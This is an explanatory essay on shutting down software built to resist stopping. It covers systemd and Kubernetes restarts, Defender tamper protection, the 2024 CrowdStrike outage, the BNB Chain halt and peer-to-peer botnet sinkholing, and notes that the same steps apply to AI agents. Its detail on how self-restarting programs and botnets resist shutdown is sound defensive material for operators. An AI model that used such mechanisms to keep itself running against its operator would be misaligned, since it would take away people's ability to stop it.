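# Shutting down software that is built to survive attacks

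## Why a stop order can look like an attack

A kill switch lets an authorised party stop a program or device quickly. Programs that many people depend on, such as payment systems and hospital records, need one, but they are also among the hardest to stop. To protect them from attackers and accidents, engineers set them to restart after a crash, run them on many machines at once and have them ignore commands from unknown senders. The operator, the person or body entitled to run and stop the program, may still want to shut it down, perhaps because a fault is causing continuing damage or an intruder has taken control. Most ways of stopping a program are also ways of attacking it, so hardening a program against attackers tends to make it harder for its operator to stop.

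### Terms

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable by overloading it, cutting it off or making it stop. The attacker doesn't have to steal or read anything. For example, a prankster can carry out such an attack by keeping a restaurant's only phone line busy all evening. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) describes it as an attempt by one or more machines to keep a victim from doing useful work.

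Official definitions of denial of service differ on whether a stoppage must be unauthorised to count as an attack. NIST's *denial of service (DoS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects several wordings, which mostly describe preventing authorised access or delaying urgent operations. Read literally, that includes a shopkeeper who takes down her own website, since her customers were authorised to use it. One of the wordings in ATIS's *denial of service (DoS)*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, excludes her by specifying "the unauthorized prevention of authorized access to resources". Under this wording, a stoppage is an attack when nobody with the authority to order it did so, but the stoppage itself may not show whether that was the case.

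A distributed program runs on several machines that share the work. It can keep running when one machine fails, just as a chain of bakeries can keep selling bread after a fire at one branch. When a program runs in more than one place, each running instance is a copy.

A self-protecting program detects or resists attempts to stop, change or remove it, or restarts afterward. Antivirus software that employees cannot switch off on their office laptops is a familiar example. Criminals build the same protections into the malware behind botnets, which are networks of infected machines run by whoever controls the malware.

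Kill switches differ in who is allowed to use them. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, but locking a stolen phone from another device requires the owner's password. Electricity companies have put remote off switches into smart meters, and legislators have written kill-switch requirements into bills on AI, so the question of who may use a kill switch now also arises for power supplies and AI systems.

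### The same act from two senders

An attacker who has broken into a company's network and wants to take down its website can end the process (the running program), disconnect the machine from the outside world, or remove the machine altogether. An operator who decides to close the site has the same options, and each has the same effect on the program no matter who chooses it.

Engineers who want the site to survive the attacker write a defence that starts a new process when one disappears, and starts a copy elsewhere when a machine disappears. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, restarts failed programs and replaces lost copies so that the specified number keeps running. Such a defence works without information about who caused the loss. Much of its value comes from this, because it can also recover from crashes and power cuts that nobody intended.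 But it also means that the defence undoes a shutdown by the operator as readily as one by the attacker.

An operator may want to stop a process, a service, or every copy of the software, and each requires a different action. Ending a process stops one running program on one machine. A service is the job that the process was doing, and a supervisor may start a new process to continue it. Under systemd, which supervises services on many Linux machines, an administrator can have a service restart whenever its process dies, by default after a tenth of a second. If the administrator gives the stop command through systemd itself, the service stays down. The process ends in either case, but the stop command goes through the supervisor, which accepts it only from accounts with the right permission. Even then, the service has stopped on only one machine. Stopping every copy also requires reaching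 the other machines and whatever mechanism maintains the number of copies.

Even a cleverer defence that tried to infer the sender from the circumstances would have limits. Handley and Rescorla note that a sufficiently subtle attack looks, even in principle, like a flash crowd, a sudden rush of innocent visitors. In 1994 the computer scientist Roger Needham described a similar problem with burglar alarms. A burglar cuts the wire to an alarmed vault and withdraws a short distance. The police, the alarm company and the owner arrive, find the alarm dead, assume a fault and go home until the morning. The burglar then goes in.

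Attackers can also exploit this kind of guesswork. Some intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for attacks, automatically block any machine that appears hostile. An attacker can therefore get an innocent machine blocked by forging hostile traffic in its name, as Handley and Rescorla point out. Locking an account after a few wrong passwords has the same weakness, because anyone who knows the username can enter wrong passwords until the account locks. In effect, a rule that stops something whenever conditions look bad lets anyone who can make them look bad issue a stop order.

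Wi-Fi is an unusually clean test case because its stop order is a single short message, which a device or an access point (the base station) sends to end a connection. Bellardo and Savage (2003), in *802.11 Denial-of-Service Attacks*, pointed out that this message carried no proof of who sent it, so the receiver relied on an address that the sender had filled in. They set up an access point, a monitoring station and four client computers, each transferring a large file, and used a seventh machine to forge disconnect messages. An eight-second attack on one client halted its transfer at once, and the client needed more than a minute to regain its earlier speed. When they attacked all four clients for 26 seconds, traffic almost stopped. The access point had worked as designed, complying with a well-formed request to disconnect.

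### What a digital signature proves

To distinguish a real stop order from an attack, a program needs proof of who gave the order, usually a digital signature. The operator's software generates two mathematically linked keys. The operator keeps the signing key secret and gives every copy of the program the verification key, which can be public. To give an order *m*, the operator computes a signature *s* = Sign(signing key, *m*) and sends both *m* and *s*. Each copy then computes Verify(verification key, *m*, *s*), which is true only if someone holding the signing key signed exactly that message. The check fails if an attacker changes "stop server 2" to "stop all servers" in transit.

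Nobody knows a practical way to work out a sound scheme's signing key from its verification key, so an attacker who captures one server and reads everything on it still cannot sign orders to the others. A shared password would not give this protection, because every copy would have to store it and an attacker could read it from any one of them.

A valid signature stays valid, so an attacker who records a genuine stop order on Monday could send it again on Friday. Designers therefore put a serial number or an expiry time inside the signed message, so that the program can reject a repeated or expired order. Checking signatures also takes processor time. Handley and Rescorla warn that if a machine must do a lot of cryptographic computation before it can discard a bad message, an attacker can overload it by sending bad messages.

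The larger weakness is that a signature identifies a key but not who is using it. In *Who Controls the off Switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) count the keys behind smart meters' off switches as part of a new strategic vulnerability, since a thief who has an energy company's signing key can send its customers' meters valid orders to cut the supply. They add that the attacker might just as well have taken a job at the company, in which case keeping outsiders away from the key would not help.

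A genuine order must also reach the program. It travels over a control channel, which often runs on the same network as everything else. Handley and Rescorla describe cases in which a flood of traffic can keep administrators from logging in to a router remotely, even with the right key, so they cannot take the steps that would end the attack.

### Failed stops and false stops

A kill switch can therefore go wrong in two ways. In a failed stop, the operator orders a stop and the program keeps running. In a false stop, the program stops although no authorised party wanted it to. The escalator's designers accept false stops because a needless halt only makes a few people climb a short way, while someone may lose a hand in a failed stop. The phone's designers worry more about false stops, in which strangers lock other people's phones.

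Suppose an online shop runs three copies of its web service on three servers, and any one copy can serve all the customers, though slowly. At first, no copy restarts automatically. An operator can take the shop offline by ending the three processes, which rarely fails, but an attacker who knows how to crash a copy can also easily take it offline by crashing all three.

The company then adds automatic replacement, so that a new copy starts within ten seconds of an old one disappearing. To keep the shop closed, the attacker now has to bring down all three copies within the same ten seconds, and do so repeatedly. One night, a fault makes the shop charge every customer twice. The engineer on duty ends the three processes by hand, but the automatic replacement that makes attacks harder also undoes her shutdown, and ten seconds later three new copies are charging customers twice.

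To prevent a repeat, the company adds a stop command that sets the required number of copies to zero. This solves the engineer's problem, but it also lets an attacker who can send the command take down all three copies with one message, and the replacement mechanism won't restore them. Requiring a signature blocks forged commands, but it also prevents an engineer whose signing key is in a locked office from stopping the shop from home. The signature protects only the command. As Needham remarked, explosives can always deny service, and an attacker who can destroy the three servers can stop the shop without sending a command.

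### Changes that help with both

Reducing one error does not always increase the other. Wi-Fi shows a real trade-off and then a way to avoid it. Bellardo and Savage knew that the direct remedy was to authenticate the disconnect message, but existing equipment lacked the processing power, so they tried a stopgap. Their modified access point held each disconnect request for ten seconds and discarded it if the client sent more data during that time. They reasoned that a client that had really left would have stopped sending data. With this change, the forged messages had almost no effect.

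Genuine disconnections were delayed as well, and an attacker could hold one up indefinitely by sending fake data in the client's name. The defense therefore reduced false stops but could make a genuine one fail. Bellardo and Savage thought this was unlikely to matter much in practice, which seems fair for a Wi-Fi connection. A ten-second delay could matter much more for a program that is losing money or damaging equipment.

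Later versions of Wi-Fi do authenticate the message, using keys shared by the client and the access point rather than signatures. Carbajal and Akbarfam (2026), in *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks*, tested this protection by attacking three client devices five times under each of five security settings. Forged messages disconnected every client under the three settings without protection, in a median time of about a quarter of a second, and none under the two settings with it. Fifteen trials per setting is a small sample, and the experiment covered only straightforward forgery; Carbajal and Akbarfam cite earlier researchers who found other ways to deny service on protected networks. The result is still easy to believe, because authentication should block forged messages. Besides reducing false stops, authentication removes one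 cause of failed stops, since an access point that can check the sender has no reason to wait ten seconds before acting on the message.

Giving control messages priority over ordinary traffic can also protect the control channel's capacity, making a flood less likely to disable the service and the operator's order more likely to get through. Good routers already prioritize the messages they use to agree on routes, although Handley and Rescorla caution that this is not a complete solution.

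Some repairs reduce one error without affecting the other. The "ping of death", a malformed message that crashed many operating systems in 1996, let anyone cause a false stop, and fixing the faulty code took no control away from operators. The conflict arises mainly when measures such as restarts and delays keep a program running through events whose origin it cannot check, or when a stop order must meet extra conditions.

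Anyone building or judging a kill switch can start by finding what keeps the program running on a single machine, then work out how to reach every copy on other machines. The next step is to decide who may give the stop order, how it will reach the program during an attack, and what the program should do when no message arrives. The last step is to test the switch. The same steps apply, in the same order, to AI services and agents.

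## Stopping a program that restarts and defends itself on one machine

If an administrator ends a process and it comes back a moment later, something else on the machine has restarted it. Unless she cuts the power or the network, she has to find every mechanism that keeps the program running before it will stay stopped, and there may be several. A service manager may restart the program, a second process may monitor it, a start-up entry may launch it when the machine boots, and security software may have its own protections. To find them all, she can ask what would bring each mechanism back if she removed it, and continue until she reaches a setting that a person controls.

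### Service managers, watchdogs and start-up entries

On Linux machines that use systemd, an administrator can choose among seven restart rules, from "no" (the default) to "always". The systemd manual recommends "on-failure" for long-running services.

Under this rule, whether the service restarts depends on how an administrator ends the process by hand. The ordinary termination signal lets the program close its files and exit. systemd normally counts that as a clean exit and leaves the service down. If the program doesn't respond and the administrator kills it outright, systemd counts that as a failure and restarts the service.

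The authorised way to stop the program is systemd's stop command, which ends the process by force if it hasn't closed within a set time. Some types of service can repeatedly send systemd requests for more time, so a faulty program may delay its own shutdown.

A program can also freeze without exiting. To handle this, systemd has a watchdog that requires the service to send a short message at regular intervals. If the messages stop, systemd ends the process and, under most of the restart rules that engineers use, starts a new one. This can surprise an administrator who pauses a suspicious program to examine it, because the paused program also stops sending messages and systemd soon replaces it.

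systemd also limits how often a service may start within a given period and leaves it down once it reaches the limit. Otherwise a program that crashes at every start would loop forever. But an attacker who can crash the service fast enough can use the limit to cause a false stop that lasts until someone steps in. Engineers can make this harder by lengthening the pause after each attempt, for example from 10 seconds to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, at the price of a slower recovery.

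An attacker may first end the process that watches a program and restarts it, so some software runs two processes that watch and restart each other. If each checks on the other once a second, an administrator who ends one has at most a second to end the other, which is usually too little time to do it by hand. The administrator can instead use a command that stops both, such as one provided by the software's maker. If both processes belong to one systemd service, stopping the service is enough, because systemd by default ends every process in it. A designer who builds such a pair should build a command that stops both at the same time as the pair itself.

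A service stopped through its manager usually starts again when the machine restarts, because a separate start-up entry controls what runs then. These entries let services recover from a power cut or a forced reboot. Windows keeps them in several places, including its list of services, its scheduled tasks and the registry, a database of settings. Under systemd, disabling a service removes its start-up entry, but another program can still start it. "Masking" the service blocks every start until an administrator reverses the setting. If the start-up entry is left in place, the program may seem to be gone until an update reboots the machine weeks later.

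### A worked example with three copies

The same search works on a cluster, a group of machines that run programs jointly. The Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet* describes the part of Kubernetes that keeps a set number of copies of a program running. In its example, the operator declares in a file that three copies of a small web program called "frontend" should run. A controller, a program that repeats the same check, compares the declared number with the number it finds, then creates any missing copies or deletes any extra ones.

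Suppose the operator wants to shut frontend down and deletes one of its three copies. Now *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, so the controller creates another copy under a new name. If she deletes all three, the controller creates three more.

Other reasonable attempts can fail too. The controller identifies its copies by a label. If the operator removes the label from one copy, that copy keeps running, but the controller stops counting it and starts a replacement, so four copies run instead of three. If she deletes the controller, Kubernetes deletes the copies too by default, but one option leaves all three serving users with nothing managing them.

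Setting *d* to zero works here, as in the online shop. With *d* = 0 and *c* = 3, the controller that had been undoing the shutdown deletes all three copies. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when an operator deletes a controller of an older type, the command-line tool automatically sets *d* to zero and waits before deleting the controller. Copies can take a long time to close, so the operator should check how many are still running rather than assume that setting *d* to zero has stopped them.

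Stopping the program generally requires changing or disabling whatever controls whether it runs. If someone only ends a process or deletes a copy, the controller will try to run the program again at its next check.

Most operators set *d* through a Deployment, an object one level above the ReplicaSet. They then have to set the zero in the Deployment, which would otherwise restore the old number. An autoscaler may in turn control the Deployment's number, adding copies when the program is busy and removing them when it is quiet. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, setting the number to zero also switches the autoscaler off for that program, provided that the autoscaler's minimum is above zero. It stays off until someone changes either the Deployment's number or the autoscaler's minimum.

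Other tools have no such exception. Many teams keep the declared state of their programs in Git, a system that records every change to a set of files, and use a tool called Argo CD to make the cluster match the files. Under the self-healing option in Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool reverses changes made directly on the cluster, by default after five seconds. If the file declares three copies and an operator sets the live number to zero, Argo CD will soon restore the three copies, so she has to change the number in the file. Deleting the file doesn't stop the program, because Argo CD by default leaves a program running when its file disappears, as a safeguard against mistakes. Even without Argo CD, a colleague who applies an old file that still declares three copies will start the program again.

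GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, had management software for Kubernetes that kept restoring the usual number of copies of a program after administrators had set it to zero by hand, which they needed to do for backups. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* changed the software to leave a zero alone. The program now stays stopped whether an administrator or an intruder set the number to zero.

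### Protected processes and tamper protection

A service manager or controller will stop a program for anyone with the right permission on the machine or cluster. Makers of security software can't accept that, because an intruder often already has an administrator's permissions. Someone who plans to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom would naturally switch off the antivirus early, and the ordinary commands would do it from an administrator's account.

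Windows can run a security product's main service as a protected process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then blocks ordinary programs from ending the service or altering its memory, even if an administrator launched them. Software signed by the product's maker can still stop the service, so the authorised way to shut it down is through the maker's uninstaller or management console. Some makers also require a removal password or token from the console, so that an intruder who controls only that machine can't run the uninstaller.

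Tamper protection extends the defence to the product's settings. In Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, it blocks attempts to end or suspend processes, stop services and change registry settings, according to Microsoft. It blocks legitimate administrators too. Companies usually manage their Windows machines through Group Policy, which sends settings to all of them at once, but Microsoft warns that Defender ignores Group Policy changes to protected settings. Tamper protection also blocks rival security software. Broadcom's *Windows Defender is not disabled when turning off coexistence mode* says that its Symantec product can't switch Defender off while tamper protection is on, even at the customer's request.

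Microsoft provides a troubleshooting mode for getting past Defender's self-protection. Someone with permission to manage security settings turns it on for one machine from the Defender web portal, and a local administrator can then change settings that company policy normally locks, including tamper protection. The mode ends after four hours, and the earlier settings return. A machine can spend at most eight hours a day in it. Defender records the settings before and after, and the machine's user gets a notice when the mode starts and ends.

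The time limit closes a forgotten exception automatically, and an intruder who used the mode would show up in the records. The mode is limited as an emergency stop, though. The order can take up to 15 minutes to reach the machine, which is acceptable when two products conflict but slow if the antivirus is blocking a hospital's records system. Local administrators can change how Defender behaves in this mode, but they still can't turn it off or uninstall it. Above all, the decision is now made in a web portal, so the machine must be running and connected to receive the order.

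The maker can also leave the decision to a local administrator, as Microsoft does on Macs if the company hasn't set a rule. The administrator can then change tamper protection with a single command. If the company has set a rule in its device-management system, that rule overrides both the portal and the local settings. The program is therefore easier to stop on a Mac that nobody manages centrally, both for the owner and for an intruder with the same permissions.

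When a product's fault prevents the machine from receiving commands, the only authorised way left to stop it is a recovery boot. The machine starts in a mode that loads minimal software, and someone then repairs or removes the product. This usually requires a person at the keyboard, who also needs a recovery key if the disk is encrypted. The process is a nuisance for one laptop, but in July 2024 administrators had to do it for a very large number of machines at once.

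### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Companies install CrowdStrike's Falcon security software on each machine as a "sensor" that watches for attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel. A serious memory error there halts the whole machine, whereas Windows responds to the same error in an ordinary program by ending only that program.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a routine update that crashed Windows. The update contained new data for detecting attacks but didn't change the sensor's program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch between this data and the code that interpreted it. The new type of detection rule had 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied the interpreter with only 20 (The Hacker News, 2024). Earlier rules hadn't used the last input, so the mismatch had done no harm. The rules released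 on 19 July did use it, and the sensor crashed Windows by reading memory beyond the end of the list of 20.

Several checks could have caught the error. CrowdStrike's validation tool approved the data on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be there, and the interpreter didn't check the length of the list before reading from it. SecurityWeek also noted that there was no test for this case.

Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). Machines running Linux or macOS, which didn't use the faulty file, were not affected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. But many of the affected machines belonged to companies that run critical services. The journalist Eric Geller puts the damage in the billions of dollars.

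CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in less than an hour and a half, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it but did little for those that had crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so that malware can't load before it. On the crashed machines, it read the faulty file at each start and crashed Windows again. The tools administrators use for remote repair load later. Some machines stayed up just long enough to download the corrected file, so restarting them several times could fix them. On many others, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

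The update acted like a kill switch triggered by mistake. It stopped millions of machines, and the same fault cut off the control channel that could have switched the sensor off. Loading the sensor early is a sound defence against malware, but it also meant that nothing on the machine could intervene before the sensor failed.

Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July compared with the week before, and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was almost back to normal after ten days.

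These percentages make the repair look somewhat faster than it was, because they cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If one sensor in five had crashed, for example, a shortfall of 3% on 24 July would mean 15% of the crashed machines were still down. The figures also count a machine as soon as it is running again, even if the airline or hospital that uses it isn't yet working normally.

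### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's first measures covered repair and the release of updates. In late 2024, it announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators repair a machine remotely when Windows can't start, and planned to give it to volunteer testers in early 2025. The tool runs from the recovery environment, so it doesn't depend on the software that has failed. Security companies also agreed with Microsoft to release updates in stages and monitor the results. If a faulty update crashes the first few thousand machines, the company can hold it back from the rest.

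The larger change is to move security software out of the kernel. In June 2025, Microsoft promised a private preview of a new platform on which antivirus products could run in user mode, where ordinary programs run (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows observes activity such as file access and process starts and notifies the security product, which can have Windows block it. Windows also has mechanisms to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

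Few customers benefit from the platform yet. Microsoft lists eight products that will adopt it, with dates from the last quarter of 2026 to the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike's Falcon should adopt it in the first quarter of 2027, and Microsoft's own Defender should do so in preview that same quarter.

Not all the vendors intend to leave the kernel, either. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, says that the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have. The argument for keeping that protection is that security products need a detailed view of what the operating system is doing, which Microsoft accepts, and that code in the kernel can see an operation before it completes and block it. Kernel code is also harder to switch off. An intruder with an administrator's permissions can try to end a program in user mode, and something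 more privileged has to stop him. CrowdStrike applies similar reasoning to its kill switch for AI agents, which it is building into the environment where the agents run (CrowdStrike, 2026).

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that each vendor needs its own code in the kernel. Windows could watch and protect on behalf of all of them, which is roughly what the new platform offers. It is hard to judge whether it offers enough until independent testers have compared the new products with the old ones. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out the drawback that detection will depend more on a single component controlled by Microsoft. It adds that a security product in user mode can still freeze, slow the machine down or apply a wrong rule, though the damage should be easier to contain.

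Microsoft hasn't banned other companies' security software from the kernel, so machines with Falcon will probably still run CrowdStrike code there in 2027. If that code fails, customers will depend on staged updates to limit the number of crashes and on remote recovery to repair the machines.

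## Stopping every copy of a program on many machines

An operator who stops a program on one machine may still have it running on ninety-nine others. How much trouble the remaining copies cause depends on what they can do by themselves. A copy of a web service can usually keep running alone. A worm, which is malware that spreads without help, makes new copies of itself. The machines that run a blockchain have to agree before they do anything, so if enough of them stop, the rest halt too. In each case, the operator can roughly estimate the size of the job with a short calculation.

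### When any copy can carry on alone

Suppose a program runs as *n* copies, any one of which can do the whole job, and an order to stop works on each copy with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, the chance that every copy stops is

P(all stop) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, an operator with two copies stops both 98% of the time. With 100 copies, the chance of stopping them all falls to 37%, and on average one copy survives. Someone who has seen the command work every time on a few machines could easily miss this.

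Repeating the order helps a great deal. A copy then survives only if every attempt on it fails, so with *m* independent attempts the chance of a clean stop is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.99 this gives:

| Copies | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |

To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100 copies in a single attempt, the command would have to work on each copy 9,999 times in 10,000, so it is usually easier to send an ordinary command twice.

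The table assumes that a second attempt succeeds or fails independently of the first, which often isn't true. A laptop that was switched off for the first order will also miss one sent a minute later. The operator has to repeat the order when the laptop comes back, or reach it by another route. The table also assumes that the surviving copies don't restart the stopped ones between attempts, as the controllers in the previous section would.

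Failures can also be correlated across copies. In the extreme case, the order works on all 100 copies with probability 0.99 and otherwise on none of them, perhaps because every copy has the same bug. The chance of a clean stop is then 99%, compared with 37% when copies fail independently. The average number of survivors is still one, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 100 keep running, and repeating the order won't help. For that case the operator needs a second way to stop the program that doesn't depend on the same code. Shared faults are a realistic worry because copies of a program are identical by design. In July 2024, a single error in a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of machines.

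### When copies make more copies

If each copy creates new copies at a rate *r* and defenders remove copies at a rate *k*, the expected number after *t* hours is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*r* − *k*)*t*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. The total falls only if *k* is larger than *r*. A clean-up team that removes thousands of copies a day makes no progress if the program creates as many.

If there are 10,000 copies, with *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.3 an hour, the expected number shrinks at a net rate of 0.2 an hour and reaches one after ln(10,000)/0.2, or about 46 hours. This is an average, so the actual number may be zero or several. If each copy multiplies or disappears at random at these rates, the chance that none is left after 46 hours is only about 51%. The team would need about 67 hours in total to have a 99% chance of removing them all.

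Stopping early wastes most of the work. After 23 hours the team has cut the number of copies from 10,000 to about 100, a 99% reduction that looks like success. If the team stops then, the remaining copies multiply unopposed and reach 10,000 again 46 hours later.

The team does better if it can stop the copying first. With *r* = 0 and the same removal rate, the expected number takes 31 hours to fall to one, and a pause in removal only delays the finish. An operator should therefore switch off whatever creates copies before removing any, just as in a Kubernetes cluster the operator has to change the declared number of copies before deleting them.

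Constant rates are a simplification. A worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of machines to infect, which helps the defenders. But removal slows down too, because defenders clean the easy machines first, and the last ones tend to belong to people who don't respond when contacted.

### When the copies have to agree

Some distributed systems have to give correct results even if an intruder controls some of their machines. A compromised machine might report to one neighbour that a payment went through and to another that it didn't. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. A standard design uses 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* faulty ones, and the system accepts a decision only when a quorum of 2*f* + 1 machines has approved it.

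A quorum larger than 2*f* + 1 could leave the system waiting forever, because *f* of the 3*f* + 1 machines may never answer. A smaller quorum could allow contradictory decisions, because two quorums might have no honest machine in common. Any two quorums of 2*f* + 1 share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 machines. At most *f* of those are dishonest, so at least one is honest and won't approve two contradictory decisions.

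If *f* + 1 machines stop, only 2*f* remain, one too few for a quorum. The remaining machines stay on but can't approve anything. A system of 100 machines (*f* = 33) halts when 34 of them stop. The operator therefore doesn't need a reliable stop command. Even if the command works only half the time on each machine, sending it to all 100 will stop at least 34 of them more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker can also halt the system by stopping 34 machines, or fewer if some have already broken down. The system can resume as soon as one of the 34 comes back, so an operator who wants it to stay down has to keep all 34 off.

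Stopping the machines that control a service doesn't always stop the service. Kubernetes stores the number of copies each service should run in a small database that needs a majority of its own machines to work. If that majority stops, Kubernetes can't replace lost copies or accept commands, but the copies already running continue to serve users. An operator who tried to shut down a service this way would leave it running and lose the ability to stop it by setting its number of copies to zero.

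### The halt of BNB Chain

An attack in October 2022 forced an emergency halt of BNB Smart Chain, a large blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 6 October, an attacker used a forged proof to withdraw 2 million BNB, the chain's currency, from a bridge between this chain and a sister chain. BNB Smart Chain depends on machines called validators to approve its transactions. Fortune (2022) reported that Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend" the chain.

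BNB Chain had no single switch for halting its blockchain. According to BNB Chain (2022), "decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped", and its staff had to contact the validators one by one. The chain had 44 validators, 26 of them active, in different time zones, which delayed the halt.

The delay was expensive, though the halt saved most of the money. The attacker tried to take about $560 million and moved more than $100 million to other blockchains, which the halt did not affect, according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* (2022). The chain was down for several hours.

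A 3*f* + 1 system of 25 machines would halt after nine stops. BNB Chain doesn't give a threshold for its own network, and Zhao asked every validator to stop, so the case can't confirm that number. It does show that a system without a central off switch can still be shut down in practice if the people who run the machines can be reached and agree to stop them. In the same statement, BNB Chain promised to keep adding validators. That should make the chain harder to capture, but it will also make the next halt slower if staff still have to call people individually.

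### Finding machines that nobody listed

Unlike BNB Chain's staff, defenders who want to stop a botnet don't know whom to call, and the people who infected the machines have good reason to hide which ones they are.

Older botnets take orders from a central server, so defenders can cut off every infected machine, or bot, by seizing that server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize. In the May 2013 paper *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues measured the eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012 and tested ways of disrupting them. Their figures describe the botnets of that time, but finding every copy is still a problem.

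A botnet can be modeled as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an infected machine, and an arrow from A to B means that A has B's address. A machine's outgoing arrows point to the machines it can contact, which make up its peer list. The number of incoming arrows measures its popularity, and orders spread faster through popular machines.

In the model, machines differ in whether others can contact them. Some accept incoming connections. Many more are behind a home router or a company firewall, so they can connect to other machines but can't receive connections. Others are offline, though their addresses remain on other machines' lists.

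Researchers can count the machines in a botnet by crawling the network. They ask a known bot for its peer list, then ask the machines on that list for theirs, and continue until no new addresses appear. A crawler can't contact a machine behind a firewall, so it finds that machine only if another bot lists it. Researchers can also use a sensor, a computer that joins the botnet as an ordinary member and records which machines contact it. Machines behind firewalls still make outgoing connections, so a sensor can detect them if enough bots have the sensor's address. Rossow and colleagues deployed their sensors three weeks in advance so that their addresses would spread to many bots.

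They then ran both methods for the same 24 hours:

| Botnet | Addresses found by crawling | Addresses found by a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (one of four networks) | 350,436 | 443,039 |

Stopping every copy of Sality version 3 that the crawler found would have reached about 2.5% of the addresses that the sensor recorded. The crawler found so few because a Sality bot shares only one address per request and lists only machines that others can reach. ZeroAccess bots list everything, so crawling works much better on them.

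The sensor counts are also inexact, because the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses, and several machines can share one. Zeus bots carry a fixed identifier, which showed that the sensor's 193,495 addresses belonged to about 140,000 machines. An error of that size can't explain a fortyfold gap. The sensor also missed about 12% of the Sality addresses that the crawler had found. If it missed the same share of all the others, the true total would have been about 1.04 million, but nobody can check that assumption, and some of the crawler's addresses may have been out of date.

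The botnet's population also kept changing. The Zeus sensor recorded up to 25,000 new infections in a day, about 18% of the 140,000 machines. On such a day, a clean-up campaign would have had to disinfect more than 25,000 computers to shrink the botnet.

The operator of a lawful program can use the same two methods and should expect a similar, if smaller, gap. Querying known machines for other running copies resembles a crawl, and will miss a copy that a developer started on a test server and forgot. Requiring every copy to report to a central register works like a sensor. It finds the forgotten copy as long as that copy can make outbound connections, and the operator can then check the shutdown against the register.

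### Cutting the bots off from their controller

Once defenders have found the machines, they can try sending them a stop order, but the bots may reject it. All the peer-to-peer botnets active in late 2012 accepted only commands with a valid digital signature, the precaution recommended in the first section. Storm, a botnet from 2007, didn't check signatures, and researchers demonstrated in 2008 that anyone could send its bots a program to run. When bots do check, defenders need the signing key, which whoever shut down the Mozi botnet in 2023 had.

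The signature protects only the orders, so a bot can't tell whether a machine that offers to exchange addresses is another bot or a researcher. Rossow and colleagues explain that proving membership would require a central authority that everyone trusts, which a self-organising network doesn't have. Defenders who can't give the bots orders may therefore still be able to keep orders from reaching them.

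In sinkholing, defenders redirect a botnet's traffic to their own machines, called sinkholes, so that the bots lose contact with their controller. In the graph, this means replacing arrows until every live bot points to at least one sinkhole and to no other bot that it could reach. Defenders first spread the sinkholes' addresses through the network, then remove the real bots from one another's lists. Finally, they block any other route by which the controller could regain control of the bots.

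Defenders have to cut off bots across the whole network at roughly the same time. When Rossow and colleagues cut off single bots as a test, those behind firewalls stayed isolated, but those that accepted incoming connections soon recovered. Emptying a bot's peer list stops it from contacting other bots, but they still have its address, and the next one to contact it gives it a new list.

Defenders could also split the network into pieces without inserting any sinkholes. Rossow and colleagues would keep that as a last resort, because the defenders would also lose contact with the infected machines. A sinkhole records which machines connect to it, so internet providers can notify their owners, and it lets the defenders change tactics later.

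Sality resisted sinkholing with a reputation system. Each bot keeps a score for every address on its list, raising it when the other machine answers properly and lowering it when it doesn't. New addresses can replace only those with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by behaving as bots should, but they couldn't remove established addresses from the lists kept by infected machines behind firewalls. The researchers called Sality "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

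Zeus had weaker defences within the peer-to-peer network but a backup outside it. A Zeus bot that had received no update for seven days tried a set of built-in addresses. If those failed, it used a formula to generate 1,000 domain names a week and searched among them for a new peer list. The controller also knew the formula and needed to register only one of the names, so defenders had to block all 1,000 new names each week. If they had blocked each name with 99% reliability, about ten would have remained open every week.

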